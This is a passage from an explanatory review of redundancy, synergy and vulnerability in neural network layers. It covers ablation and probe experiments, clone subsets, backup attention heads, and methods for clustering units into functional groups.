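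Redundancy about the digit rose sharply in all three layers during the first pass through the data. It then settled at a fairly low level in the first layer, but dipped and rose again in the two deeper layers. By the end, the first layer was less redundant than each of the deeper ones in all ten networks, while neither deeper layer was consistently more redundant than the other. Vulnerability fell over training in every layer of every network and was highest in the first layer.

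To test whether vulnerability predicts damage, the researchers set each unit to zero in turn and measured the loss of accuracy on new images. They did this for 15 units in each of ten networks, giving 150 results. Losing a unit with a larger share of irreplaceable information tended to reduce accuracy more. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the units on the two measures, was 0.72 overall and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the first, second and third layers. Simpler measures of a unit's importance, such as the size of its weights or how much its activity varies, did not predict the damage consistently in all three layers.

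The link has a mathematical basis. Removing a unit raises the remaining uncertainty about the digit by exactly the amount of information that was available only with that unit. Later layers cannot recover that information, even with retraining, so its loss sets a minimum for the damage.

The actual damage from removing a unit can be greater because the later weights were trained with the unit in place. In the duplicate code (c), C2 is a perfect copy of C1, but a later layer that reads only C1 still fails when C1 is removed. In the parity code (d), a later layer could compute a missing D1 from the other three units, but only if it already had the necessary connections. A unit with low vulnerability can therefore be replaced, but the trained network may still fail without it.

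Dropout reduced vulnerability much more than it increased redundancy. Further networks were trained with dropout in one of their three layers, so that a randomly chosen unit in that layer was silenced each time the network processed an image. Vulnerability in that layer fell about a hundredfold, while the network's accuracy barely changed. Redundancy rose only moderately, and mainly when dropout was applied to the first layer. Silencing one unit of a dropout-trained layer reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8–16.9% in the standard networks.

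This is compatible with the lower correlations that *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* reports, because a network can be protected against losing a unit without having units that respond alike.

The experiment is good evidence that vulnerability measures a real property of small layers. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because a layer of five units can have few redundant ones. Also, v does not measure the effect of losing several units at once, which researchers test by removing random subsets.

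### How many units must be read together

Ehrlich and colleagues measured a related property, "representational complexity", in networks of the same design. It is the smallest number of units that must be read together to obtain a piece of information, averaged over all the information about the target. It ranges from 1, when all of that information can be read from single units, to the number of units in the layer, when none of it can be obtained without reading every unit.

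Unlike r and v, this average depends on the definition of redundancy. Under Ehrlich and colleagues' definition, a local code always scores 1, and four on-off units that represent 16 items in binary score 1.67. Under a definition that finds neither redundancy nor synergy between independent bits, that binary code would score 1 instead.

In 20 networks trained on digits, complexity fell during training and from each five-unit layer to the next. In small layers at the end of a network that classifies photographs, complexity stayed level or rose slightly at first and then fell close to 1. When Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks to give the digit in binary, complexity in the hidden layers fell below that of the output code. This suggests that the decline does not happen just because the last layers approach the local code of an output with one unit per class.

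Complexity can be near 1 whether one unit or many carry a piece of information, but the rise in r and the fall in v suggest that many do. On this evidence, information about the digit is available from single units in the trained layers and is also repeated across units. The two studies share some trained networks, so they do not independently confirm each other. The trend across layers also depends on the measure. An alternative measure that Ehrlich and colleagues calculated from ordinary mutual information fell only early in training and showed no consistent order between layers.

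Ehrlich and colleagues explain why analysing a random sample of units from a wider layer can make the code look simpler or more complex than it is. A sample of five units misses any information that requires six, so the code looks simpler. The code looks more complex when information that seems to require two sampled units is also available from a single unit outside the sample.

Combining units into groups is safer. If each group contains d units, the true complexity lies between the value for the groups and d times that value. This range is useful for pairs, where the limits differ by a factor of two, but if 1,000 units are divided into five groups, the limits differ by a factor of 200.

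### Synergy in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied a decomposition to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens. Several language models wrote 100-token answers to prompts ranging from grammar correction to creative writing. At each token, the researchers recorded the overall size of each head's output, which is a list of numbers. For every pair of heads, they then decomposed the information that the pair's current activity carried about its activity at the next token. In one mixture-of-experts model, they used experts instead of heads.

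One study ranked each model's attention heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. By this measure, heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the first and last layers were the most redundant. The pattern held in the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In Pythia-1B, which has saved copies from different stages of training, it was absent at first and emerged gradually. Because the score is a difference between ranks, it shows where synergy is relatively high within a model but not whether synergy exceeds redundancy anywhere.

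The heads ranked high in synergy also seem to matter for performance. Silencing heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than silencing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning gave better results when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated only the other half or a random half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the difference was not significant. Each condition had five runs.

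These experiments are reasonable evidence that the ranking picks out important heads, but they don't establish that synergy makes those heads important. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the comparison sets were heads drawn at random from each whole model, so a head's position could explain some of the effect. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

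Riedl and Rosas (2026) are sympathetic to the study but point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that it measures only how common synergy is between pairs of heads. Information that requires three heads, such as the parity of three bits, may not appear in any pair. Information that a pair seems to provide only jointly may also be available from a third head alone.

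The definition of redundancy causes another difficulty. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's formula, while Riedl and Rosas describe that study as using the smaller of the two units' mutual informations. Both rules give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy in the example of B1 and B2. The joint next state of two heads is a similar target, since each head may predict only its own part. Under the second rule, two unrelated heads can therefore count as synergistic just because each one's activity persists from token to token.

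*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examines attention heads in groups of three, not just in pairs. In three models, including GPT-2 and BERT, every group of three it calculated shared less information than its pairs would suggest, which the paper interprets as higher-order redundancy. The paper measures the information heads share with one another, without reference to a separate target such as the right answer.

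One of the paper's results suggests a problem with its estimates. In BERT's first layer, nearly all pairs of heads had the same mutual information, 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. A simple count would give this value for any two heads if there were 500 examples and each produced a unique reading from each head. Three such heads would share 12.43 in total, less than the 18.65 that the three pairs add up to, so groups of three would also be measured as redundant. If the number arose this way, it reflects the sample size and not how the heads work.

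### Quantization, sample size and the choice of target

Unique readings are a general problem for information measures. An ordinary network computes activations to many decimal places, so nearly every image produces its own pattern in every layer. That pattern identifies the image and its label, even before training. Mutual information with the label is therefore at its maximum in every layer, so it cannot show whether a layer makes the digit easy to read.

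Early studies sorted the recorded activations into bins to get around this. Ehrlich and colleagues explain that the results described how the activity clusters, not how much information the network had, because the network itself still used the exact values. In their own networks and those in *Shannon observables*, the units are limited to a few levels during training as well, so the network itself can use only those levels. Too few levels harm accuracy, while too many bring back the unique patterns. *Shannon observables* repeated the digit experiment with six and ten levels and found the same main trends.

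Even when each unit is limited to a few levels, a wide layer can have far more possible patterns than there are training images. Five units with eight levels each have 32,768 possible patterns, fewer than the 60,000 training images, so some images must share a pattern. Twenty such units have more than 10¹⁸, so almost every image could have its own pattern even with one unit missing. Vulnerability would then be close to 0 whether or not the network had learned anything.

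This probably explains a result in *Shannon observables* from another network, which compresses and reconstructs images of faces and has layers of up to 2,048 units. When its middle layer, the narrowest, had 128 units, vulnerability was approximately zero in every layer throughout training. The results are more informative for middle layers of 12 to 20 units, where wider layers had higher redundancy and lower vulnerability.

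Small samples also inflate estimates of the information in single units, because every unit will have some chance association with the target. With 1,000 examples, a unit with eight levels and no relation to ten equally common classes appears to carry about 0.045 bits about them. For 1,000 such units, these errors add up to 45 bits, while the total for the layer cannot exceed 3.32 bits. The average degree of redundancy would come out at about 14, even though the layer has nothing to do with the classes. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels shows how much of the result comes from chance. Chechik and colleagues used shuffling to correct their estimates for cats.

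*Shannon observables* and Ehrlich and colleagues avoid sampling error by treating the training images as the entire population. This makes the values exact, but they describe only how the network represents images it was trained on. Ehrlich and colleagues found that, late in training, complexity was higher on new images than on training images. The gap was much wider in networks trained on randomly assigned labels, which can only be memorized. Measuring only training images can therefore make a code look simpler than it is for new inputs.

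The choice of target matters even when the calculation is exact. Here are r and v for the toy codes with three different targets:

| Code | Which input: r, v | First bit: r, v | Odd number of 1s: r, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Local | 1.45, 0 | 1.10, 0 | 1.10, 0 |
| (b) Bit | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| (c) Duplicate | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (d) Parity | 1.33, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The duplicate code (c) has the highest redundancy for the first two targets and ties with the bit code for the lowest on the third, although its activity is the same in all three cases. No single unit is enough to tell whether the number of 1s is odd, but losing any one unit doesn't remove that information because each unit has a copy.

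Redundancy grew over training in the digit classifiers, while a core of synergy grew in the language models. Both trends could occur in the same network, because the first concerns information about the correct digit and the second concerns information about the heads' own next activity.

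## How many units can a layer lose?

Vulnerability measures the information that an ideal decoder would lose if a unit were removed, but the later layers of a trained network are not ideal decoders. Researchers use two easily confused experiments to find out how many units a real layer can lose. In a retrained-probe test, they keep some of the units and train a new linear probe, a simple classifier, on those units' activations to see whether a weighted sum can still extract the information. In an ablation, they silence units and leave the rest of the network unchanged to see whether it still works.

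### Why the two experiments can disagree

In the duplicate code (c), a later layer that reads only C1 fails when C1 is removed, but a new probe could read its copy, C2. The layer containing C1 and C2 therefore looks fragile under ablation and redundant to a probe, and both results are correct.

A probe can also fail when the information is present. In the parity code (d), a linear probe trained on D2, D3 and D4 gets the first bit right for at most six of the eight inputs, although those three units determine that bit.

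Finally, a layer may carry information that the network never uses. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the units of a multilingual version of BERT by how much information they carry about grammatical properties such as tense and gender. The model represents each word with 768 units per layer. Silencing about 400 of them in layer 2, or 200–300 in layers 7 and 12, usually left the model's error rate unchanged. The rankings that gave the most accurate probes were not the best at identifying units the model uses.

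A network may still use units that can be silenced without harm. For Spanish gender in layer 2, silencing the 50 top-ranked units caused errors on only 1% of words. When Antverg and Belinkov instead shifted the same units towards their average values for the other gender, the model made errors on 49% of words, and for 37% it produced the right word in the wrong gender. The shift was up to eight times the difference between the two genders' averages, so it probably pushed some units well outside their usual range. The later layers clearly respond to these units, but the experiment doesn't show how much those layers rely on the units at ordinary values.

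### Random subsets with a new probe

The most extensive retrained-probe study is by Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They took image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept random subsets of units from the last hidden layer. They then trained probes to classify pictures from other collections. Their measure of diffused redundancy is the share of the layer that a researcher can discard at random:

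DR = 1 − f/n

Here n is the number of units in the layer, and f is the smallest subset size at which probes reach, on average, a chosen fraction δ of the full layer's accuracy. There are too many subsets to test, so Nanda and colleagues drew five at random for each of a limited number of sizes. Accuracy varied little between draws, so they call the redundancy "diffused", meaning that it does not depend on finding a few special units.

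The table gives DR for δ = 0.9, with the approximate number of units needed in brackets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. Flowers has 102 classes and Pets has 37.

| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 (115) | 0.50 (192) | 0.50 (192) | 0.80 (77) |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 (102) | 0.50 (256) | 0.50 (256) | 0.90 (51) |
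| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 (205) | 0.50 (1,024) | 0.20 (1,638) | 0.90 (205) |
| Wide ResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 (102) | 0.80 (410) | 0.50 (1,024) | 0.95 (102) |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 (205) | 0.80 (819) | 0.80 (819) | 0.95 (205) |

A ResNet50 layer can lose 90% of its units for CIFAR-10 but only 20% for Flowers, so a layer has no single degree of redundancy. All five networks need about 100 to 200 units for CIFAR-10, although their layers have between 384 and 4,096 units. High redundancy on CIFAR-10 therefore mostly reflects a wide layer and an easy task. In versions of ResNet50 trained with narrower last layers, the redundancy gradually disappeared. When the last layer had only eight units, a probe needed more than 90% of them.

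A threshold of 90% is also fairly lenient. If the full layer is right 90% of the time, a subset passes with 81% accuracy, or almost twice as many errors. As Nanda and colleagues removed units, a few classes lost much more accuracy than the rest.

To explain why random subsets work, they compared probes trained on k random units with probes trained on the top k principal components, the k directions in which the layer's activity varies most. The random units did worse when k was below about 20% of the layer's size. Above that, the two did about equally well, which suggests that a large enough random subset captures roughly as much of the useful variation as k dimensions can. But when both probes are close to the full layer's accuracy, their similar accuracy is weak evidence of how much variation either captures.

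Probes trained on k random weighted mixtures of all the units did significantly worse than probes trained on k actual units. This suggests that the units themselves matter, not just the number of dimensions. If the units were arbitrary mixtures of a few shared signals, new mixtures should have worked about as well. Some of the gap might come from how the probes were trained, since they all used the same settings and some inputs are harder to learn from than others.

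Similarity between activations is not a reliable substitute for accuracy. Nanda and colleagues also used centered kernel alignment, a score that compares which images produce similar activations in two sets of units. In a ResNet50 trained to resist small malicious changes to images, a random 10% of the units scored above 0.9 against the whole layer. The scores were much the same for all four image datasets, even though the number of units a probe needed varied between them.

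Nanda and colleagues tested nine more networks, eight trained with dropout at different strengths and one with DeCov, a penalty on correlations between units. They expected both methods to increase diffused redundancy by spreading information across the layer, but neither had much effect. This is evidence against using weak correlations as a sign of weak redundancy, in the sense of shared information about a target, but it is limited because they tried DeCov at only one strength. When they picked units at random from the whole layer, they also found diffused redundancy in a network trained so that its first 8, 16, 32 and so on units would work by themselves.

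### Removing half of a text embedding

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage, usually so that a search system can find similar passages. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues tested six embedding models on 26 search and classification tasks in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (2025). With a random half of the numbers removed, the models kept at least 90% of their original performance on average. A search system can compare the shortened lists directly, without a new probe.

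Correlations between dimensions did not explain the result. Takeshita and colleagues followed a model through training and found that its average correlation fell, while the share of performance it kept after losing half the dimensions stayed about the same. The average correlation stayed within a narrow range around 0.09, so this is a weak test of how a large change would affect performance.

Their own explanation is that many dimensions are slightly harmful, so random removal discards the bad along with the good. In one model, E5-large, removing any one of 430 of the 1,024 dimensions raised the average classification score of about 0.714, but only in the fourth decimal place. We would also expect very small effects in both directions if the dimensions shared their information, so harmful dimensions and redundancy are compatible explanations.

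As with images, how much a text embedding can lose depends on the task. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) found that shortening embeddings harmed classification least, and harmed search and similarity judgements more. Two models classified text almost as well with eight dimensions, 0.2% of the original number. E5-large, by contrast, lost about 13 points when its embeddings were cut to an eighth of their size. Takeshita and colleagues also shortened the final representations that language models use to choose the next word, and in some tasks the quality of the text collapsed.

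### Groups of equivalent units in wide layers

A stricter test is whether the original network still works, without retraining, when only a random subset of a layer's units is kept. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) silenced all but a random group of units in the last hidden layer of several image classifiers, using 500 random groups of each size. Each class's score is a weighted sum over these units, so silencing a random half of them tends to halve every score. This leaves the highest-scoring class the same unless the remaining group is too small to represent the layer.

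Above a certain size, the groups behaved like noisy copies of the whole layer, which Doimo and colleagues call "clones".

| Task | Units in layer | Smallest clone | Clones that fit in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

Four results support this description. A clone classifies nearly all the training images correctly without the other units. A weighted sum of its activations reproduces those of the whole layer almost perfectly, with R² (the share of variance explained) close to 1. The remaining errors are small and almost uncorrelated between units, like independent noise. As the group grows, its error on new images approaches that of an average over 20 networks, and the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of units in the group.

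The last result is the least conclusive. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the typical size of the noise by a factor of √n and its variance by a factor of n, and it isn't obvious which of these the error rate should follow. Doimo and colleagues cite work in which the gap shrank in proportion to 1/w for networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For CIFAR-10, the relationship also covers only groups of about 100 to 512 units. The accurate reconstruction and the uncorrelated errors are better evidence that the groups carry the same information.

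Any random 100 units in the CIFAR-10 layer form a clone, so the boundaries between clones are arbitrary and clones are not functional subgroups. Wider layers have more clones because there are more units to divide up, not because training assigns each unit to a group. Clones can also exist without pairs of units that respond alike. In the earlier example of 1,000 units that each mix the same 100 signals, the typical correlation between units was only 0.1, but any 100 units could reproduce the rest.

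This required the network to fit its training images completely and to be trained with weight decay. Without weight decay, the reconstruction errors stayed correlated however wide the layer was. Widening only the last layer of a network that was otherwise too narrow did not help either.

No clones appeared in networks trained on ImageNet, even with 8,192 units in the last layer. These networks still misclassified about 8% of their training images, and half of the layer was not enough to reproduce the other half's important variation. Yet Nanda and colleagues found that a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet could lose 90% of a 2,048-unit layer. The findings are compatible because a new probe needs only enough information to separate ten simple classes fairly well, while a clone has to do the network's original 1,000-class task with the original weights.

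The thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) describes these experiments in more detail. It appeared online in 2025 but dates from 2022, so it is not a later replication. It shows that clones form in two stages. For CIFAR-100, the full network fitted its training images after about 150 passes through the data, and the clones did so by about pass 185. During the second stage, the error on new images fell from 19.4% to 17.6%. Clone formation may have contributed, but the training schedule was also shrinking the weight updates towards zero, which could improve accuracy by itself.

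### Ablation curves in image classifiers

Ablation has a longer history in image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues silenced units in random order and plotted accuracy against the fraction removed. The more units a network can lose before its accuracy falls, the less it depends on any particular ones.

As units were removed, networks trained on images with random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorizing unrelated labels uses more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to reduce accuracy. Among 192 networks trained on correct labels with different settings, those that kept more of their accuracy as units were removed also tended to be more accurate on new images (the rank correlation between area under the ablation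 curve and accuracy on new images was 0.914).

Dropout protected networks only against the amount of damage used in training. Networks trained on random labels with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout stayed accurate until about that fraction of their units had been removed, and then accuracy fell quickly. A network can achieve this by making just enough copies of each piece of information. Testing one unit at a time would reveal that copies exist, but not how many units the layer can lose before accuracy falls.

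The harm from removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activity. Setting units to zero did less harm than fixing them at their average activation, possibly because a unit that is often at zero rarely takes its average value. Two ablation curves are comparable only if the researchers used the same replacement.

Units that responded mainly to one class were no more important than others for overall accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 networks they were slightly less important, mostly because of the early layers, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between a unit's selectivity and the accuracy lost when it was removed. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

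Silencing a unit can sharply lower accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, silenced a unit that responded to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. For more than half of the units in that layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 changes will always look big partly by chance, but the classes with the largest drops closely matched what the units responded to.

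A layer looks much less redundant when the units to remove are chosen deliberately. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit most reduced accuracy on a chosen class, and after ten removals accuracy on that class had fallen by more than 40 percentage points on average. Removing ten random units had almost no effect. The random-removal curves used by Morcos and colleagues show the effect of typical damage, so a layer that tolerates random removal may still depend on a small set of units for each class.

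### Whether other parts compensate

A network can also survive an ablation because later parts respond differently once a unit is gone. In a well-studied example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of the model's preference for the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three reduces this preference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both sets does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

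Testing one head at a time in the intact model can miss these backups, because a head with little effect may be either a backup or irrelevant. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect with and without the three main heads, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew when the main heads were removed. This ranking identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss caused similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

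Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many units that seem to back up another unit are already active and offsetting its effect, rather than switching on when it fails. Suppose unit A adds 10 points to an answer's score, unit B subtracts 6 in response to A, and everything else adds 5, for a total of 9. Silencing A also removes B's subtraction, so the total drops only to 5. The loss is 4 even though A directly contributed 10 and no other unit has replaced it.

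Ahmad and colleagues tested whether later parts of a model switch on as backups when its main units are disrupted. They used four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two units carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Besides silencing these units, the researchers changed their activation in steps, from its normal value to the value for the opposite verdict, and measured how the contributions of later parts changed. The contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later parts, 68 instead changed roughly in proportion to the change in activation, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main units. Lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted most of the variation at steps in between.

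This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those parts, at least within the normal range of activations. The proportion that opposed the main units may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts for their links to words about truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, all in opposition. If this account is right, a small loss after ablation can mean that another part of the network opposed the unit, not that the network had a spare copy of it.

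### Codes learned with unreliable units

Networks can also learn redundancy that protects against lost units. In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* (1992), Judd and Munro trained small networks to pass a symbol through a hidden layer whose units sometimes misfired. Each unit's activation lay between −1 and +1, and a misfire reversed its sign. Training used only the usual penalty for wrong outputs, with no explicit reward for protecting the message.

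Networks trained with more misfires tolerated them better afterwards because the hidden-layer patterns for different symbols were further apart, so it took more errors to turn one pattern into another. Error-correcting codes in telecommunications also rely on this kind of separation. In networks with 16 symbols and 30 hidden units, the separation grew as the misfire rate rose towards 40%. Symbols that appeared more often, or that caused more misfires, had patterns further from the others. Training was also faster with a low misfire rate than with none.

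In another experiment, the layer had six units, and one unit in each half could misfire at the same time. The network learned to represent its four symbols as 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. Each half holds three copies of one bit, so a majority vote corrects a single error. Judd and Munro had to add a reliable layer of two units to compute the two votes, because a single layer of weights cannot decode this code under these faults.

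A layer can tolerate the loss of units even when its units are uncorrelated, although the simplest protection, copying units, creates strong correlations. In the layer of seven uncorrelated parity units, any two of the eight patterns differ in exactly four units. Suppose the units take the values −1 and +1, a silenced unit gives 0, and each input has an output that sums the activations, weighted by that input's pattern. In the intact layer, the correct output scores 7 and the others score −1. After the loss of any three units, the correct output scores 4 and the others score at most 2, so the network still gives the right answer without retraining.

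## How are functional subgroups found?

Most of the ablation experiments removed units one at a time or at random. If a layer contains functional subgroups, removing a whole subgroup could do far more damage than removing the same number of random units. To test this, researchers first have to find the subgroups, and they can't use the units' positions because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary.

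Most methods follow five steps:

1. Describe each unit by a profile, such as its activations on all the examples or how much its activity varies in each task.
2. Choose a measure of how similar two profiles are.
3. Run a clustering algorithm, which puts units with similar profiles in the same group.
4. Choose the number of groups.
5. Check the groups on examples that played no part in forming them.

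### Clustering six units by hand

Suppose a layer has six on-off units, and each fires on six of 12 examples. The table lists the six examples for each unit and the correlations between the units.

| Unit | Fires on examples | U1 | U2 | U3 | U4 | U5 | U6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| U2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
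| U3 | 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| U4 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| U5 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.67 |
| U6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 1 |

Hierarchical clustering starts with every unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two units is often defined as 1 minus their correlation, which is 0 for identical units, 1 for uncorrelated units and 2 for exact opposites. With "average linkage", the distance between two groups is the mean distance over all pairs with one unit from each group.

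U1 merges with U2, and U4 with U5, at a distance of 0.33. U6 then joins U1 and U2 at 0.67, and U3 joins U4 and U5 at the same distance. The two remaining groups are 1.48 apart, and this large jump suggests stopping before they merge, which leaves {U1, U2, U6} and {U3, U4, U5}. Stopping at 0.5 would give four groups, two of them single units.

The groups change if the distance is 1 minus the absolute correlation, because a negative correlation then also brings units closer. U3 is inactive on five of the six examples that activate U1, so it is now as close to U1 as U2 is, and the groups become {U1, U2, U3} and {U4, U5, U6}. The adjusted Rand index measures how often two groupings agree about which units belong together. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The index for the old and new groupings is −0.11, so two reasonable analyses of the same matrix agree slightly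 less than expected by chance.

Both groupings are valid. The first collects units that fire together, so it suits a search for similar responses. The second collects units that carry much the same information, whether they signal it by firing or by staying silent. It is better for finding shared information because a later layer can use either kind of signal by changing the sign of a weight. In real data, 12 examples would be far too few for either grouping, because chance alone would produce correlations of around 0.3, about as large as those that placed U3 and U6 in the first grouping.

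### Groups that survive on new examples

*FlowGenesis* applies the signed version with average linkage to half of a sample of 1,000 test examples. It found three groups in the clothing network, and when these were kept fixed, they were also clear on the other half. A network that sorted news articles had clear groups too, including a large one whose neurons responded almost identically. The groups in a network trained on CIFAR-10 were smaller and less coherent.

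This check protects against chance correlations, but it is a weak test of the grouping. Correlations measured on one random half of the examples will usually be similar on the other half, so even an arbitrary division of the units can look good on both. A stricter test would cluster the units separately on each half and compare the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index.

The correlated groups in these networks may also arise because neurons are copied during training. *FlowGenesis* adds and removes neurons as the network trains. When a neuron's average activity keeps changing, the program splits it in two. The new neuron starts with almost the same incoming weights as its parent, and the two share the parent's output equally. After hundreds of such splits, the final networks had only about 50 to 65 neurons. A correlated group may therefore be a set of near-copies rather than a module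 with its own task. Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 networks went through the most splits, about 1,200 on average, yet the one examined had the weakest correlations. Tracing each neuron's ancestry would help show how much of the correlation comes from copying.

### Grouping units by task

When one network performs several tasks, researchers can describe each unit by how much its activity varies within each task. They calculate the variance of the unit's responses across each task's conditions, then divide each variance by the largest. A unit with variances of 0.04, 0.01 and 0 in three tasks has the profile (1, 0.25, 0). The k-means algorithm then sorts the units into a chosen number of groups, moving them until each unit is in the group whose average profile is closest to its own.

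Task variance measures whether a unit takes part in a task, not what it responds to. If the eight toy inputs are the conditions of one task, B1 and B2 in the bit code (b) have the same task variance, although their correlation is 0. A layer can therefore have clear task groups even if all its units are uncorrelated, and a histogram of correlations would not show them. Dividing by the largest variance can give a barely active unit the same profile as a very active one, so inactive units need to be removed first.

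*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) refines the method for networks trained on 15 tasks. It calculates a separate variance for each period of a task, since a network may first process a stimulus and then hold it in memory. It then uses hierarchical clustering, with the distance cutoff that gives the highest ratio of between-group to within-group distances.

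*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) uses k-means to cluster excitatory and inhibitory units separately in networks trained on five tasks. It tries every number of groups from 2 to 20 and picks the one with the best silhouette score, which compares each unit's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. In a representative network, this gave three excitatory groups and two inhibitory ones. All the networks had a group of units active in every task and other groups specialized for one or two.

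The activation function can affect whether such groups appear. Recurrent networks trained on 20 cognitive tasks usually had more than five groups when their activation function had no upper limit, as with ReLU. Most networks whose activation function levels off had two, the smallest number the procedure allowed. A result of two may mean that the network had no distinct groups, because neither the silhouette score nor the ratio of distances can select a single group.

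### The modularity index

The modularity index scores a proposed grouping. For a correlation matrix, let aᵢⱼ be the absolute correlation between units i and j, with the diagonal set to zero. Let kᵢ be the sum of unit i's absolute correlations with all the others, and T the sum of all the k's. The index is then

Q = (1/T) × Σ (aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all i and j in the same group. Q is the share of the total correlation that lies within groups, minus the share expected if the groups made no difference. For the six units above, it is −0.12 for the groups based on signed correlations and 0.07 for those based on absolute correlations. The index favours the second grouping because it ignores signs too. With two equally strong groups, Q cannot exceed 0.5.

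Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, used the index to test whether a penalty on shared information creates subgroups. They trained recurrent networks of 40 units to remember two bits that could change independently. They divided the units into two halves in advance. In some networks, they penalized the mutual information between the halves, which a second network estimated. All 20 networks in each condition learned the task.

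Q averaged 0.299 in the networks with the penalty and −0.016 in those without it. Q would be −0.013 if all 40 units were equally correlated, so the halves were not distinct groups in the networks without the penalty. If both halves were equally strong, a Q of 0.299 means that about 80% of the total correlation was within the halves.

These values concern only the division that the researchers chose. In a second task, where networks had to separate two mixed signals, Tomoda and colleagues also ran an algorithm that searches for the grouping with the highest modularity, without giving it information about the halves. Its groups matched the halves with a score of 0.93 in networks trained with the penalty and 0.02 in the others, where 1 means identical groupings. This is strong evidence that the penalty produced the groups, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces them, even though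 the algorithm also returned a grouping for the ordinary networks.

A network can also satisfy the penalty without dividing the task between its halves. In half of the memory runs, the connections between units did not form clear modules. In a typical case, one half of the network handled both bits, while the other was almost disconnected and its activity was largely noise. The halves shared little information because one carried hardly any.

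A network can have groups in its activity without having them in its connections. In the signal task, networks trained without a penalty on large weights had a modularity of 0.380 in their correlations but only 0.013 in their weights.

### Modules in language models

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, group neurons and input texts at the same time. They measure how strongly each neuron in a Qwen2.5 model responds to each text, relative to the neuron's usual activity. An algorithm then assigns every neuron and text to one of K modules. The assignment scores higher when neurons respond strongly to the texts in their own module, with a penalty for very small modules. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to the module that most improves this score, does the same for the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

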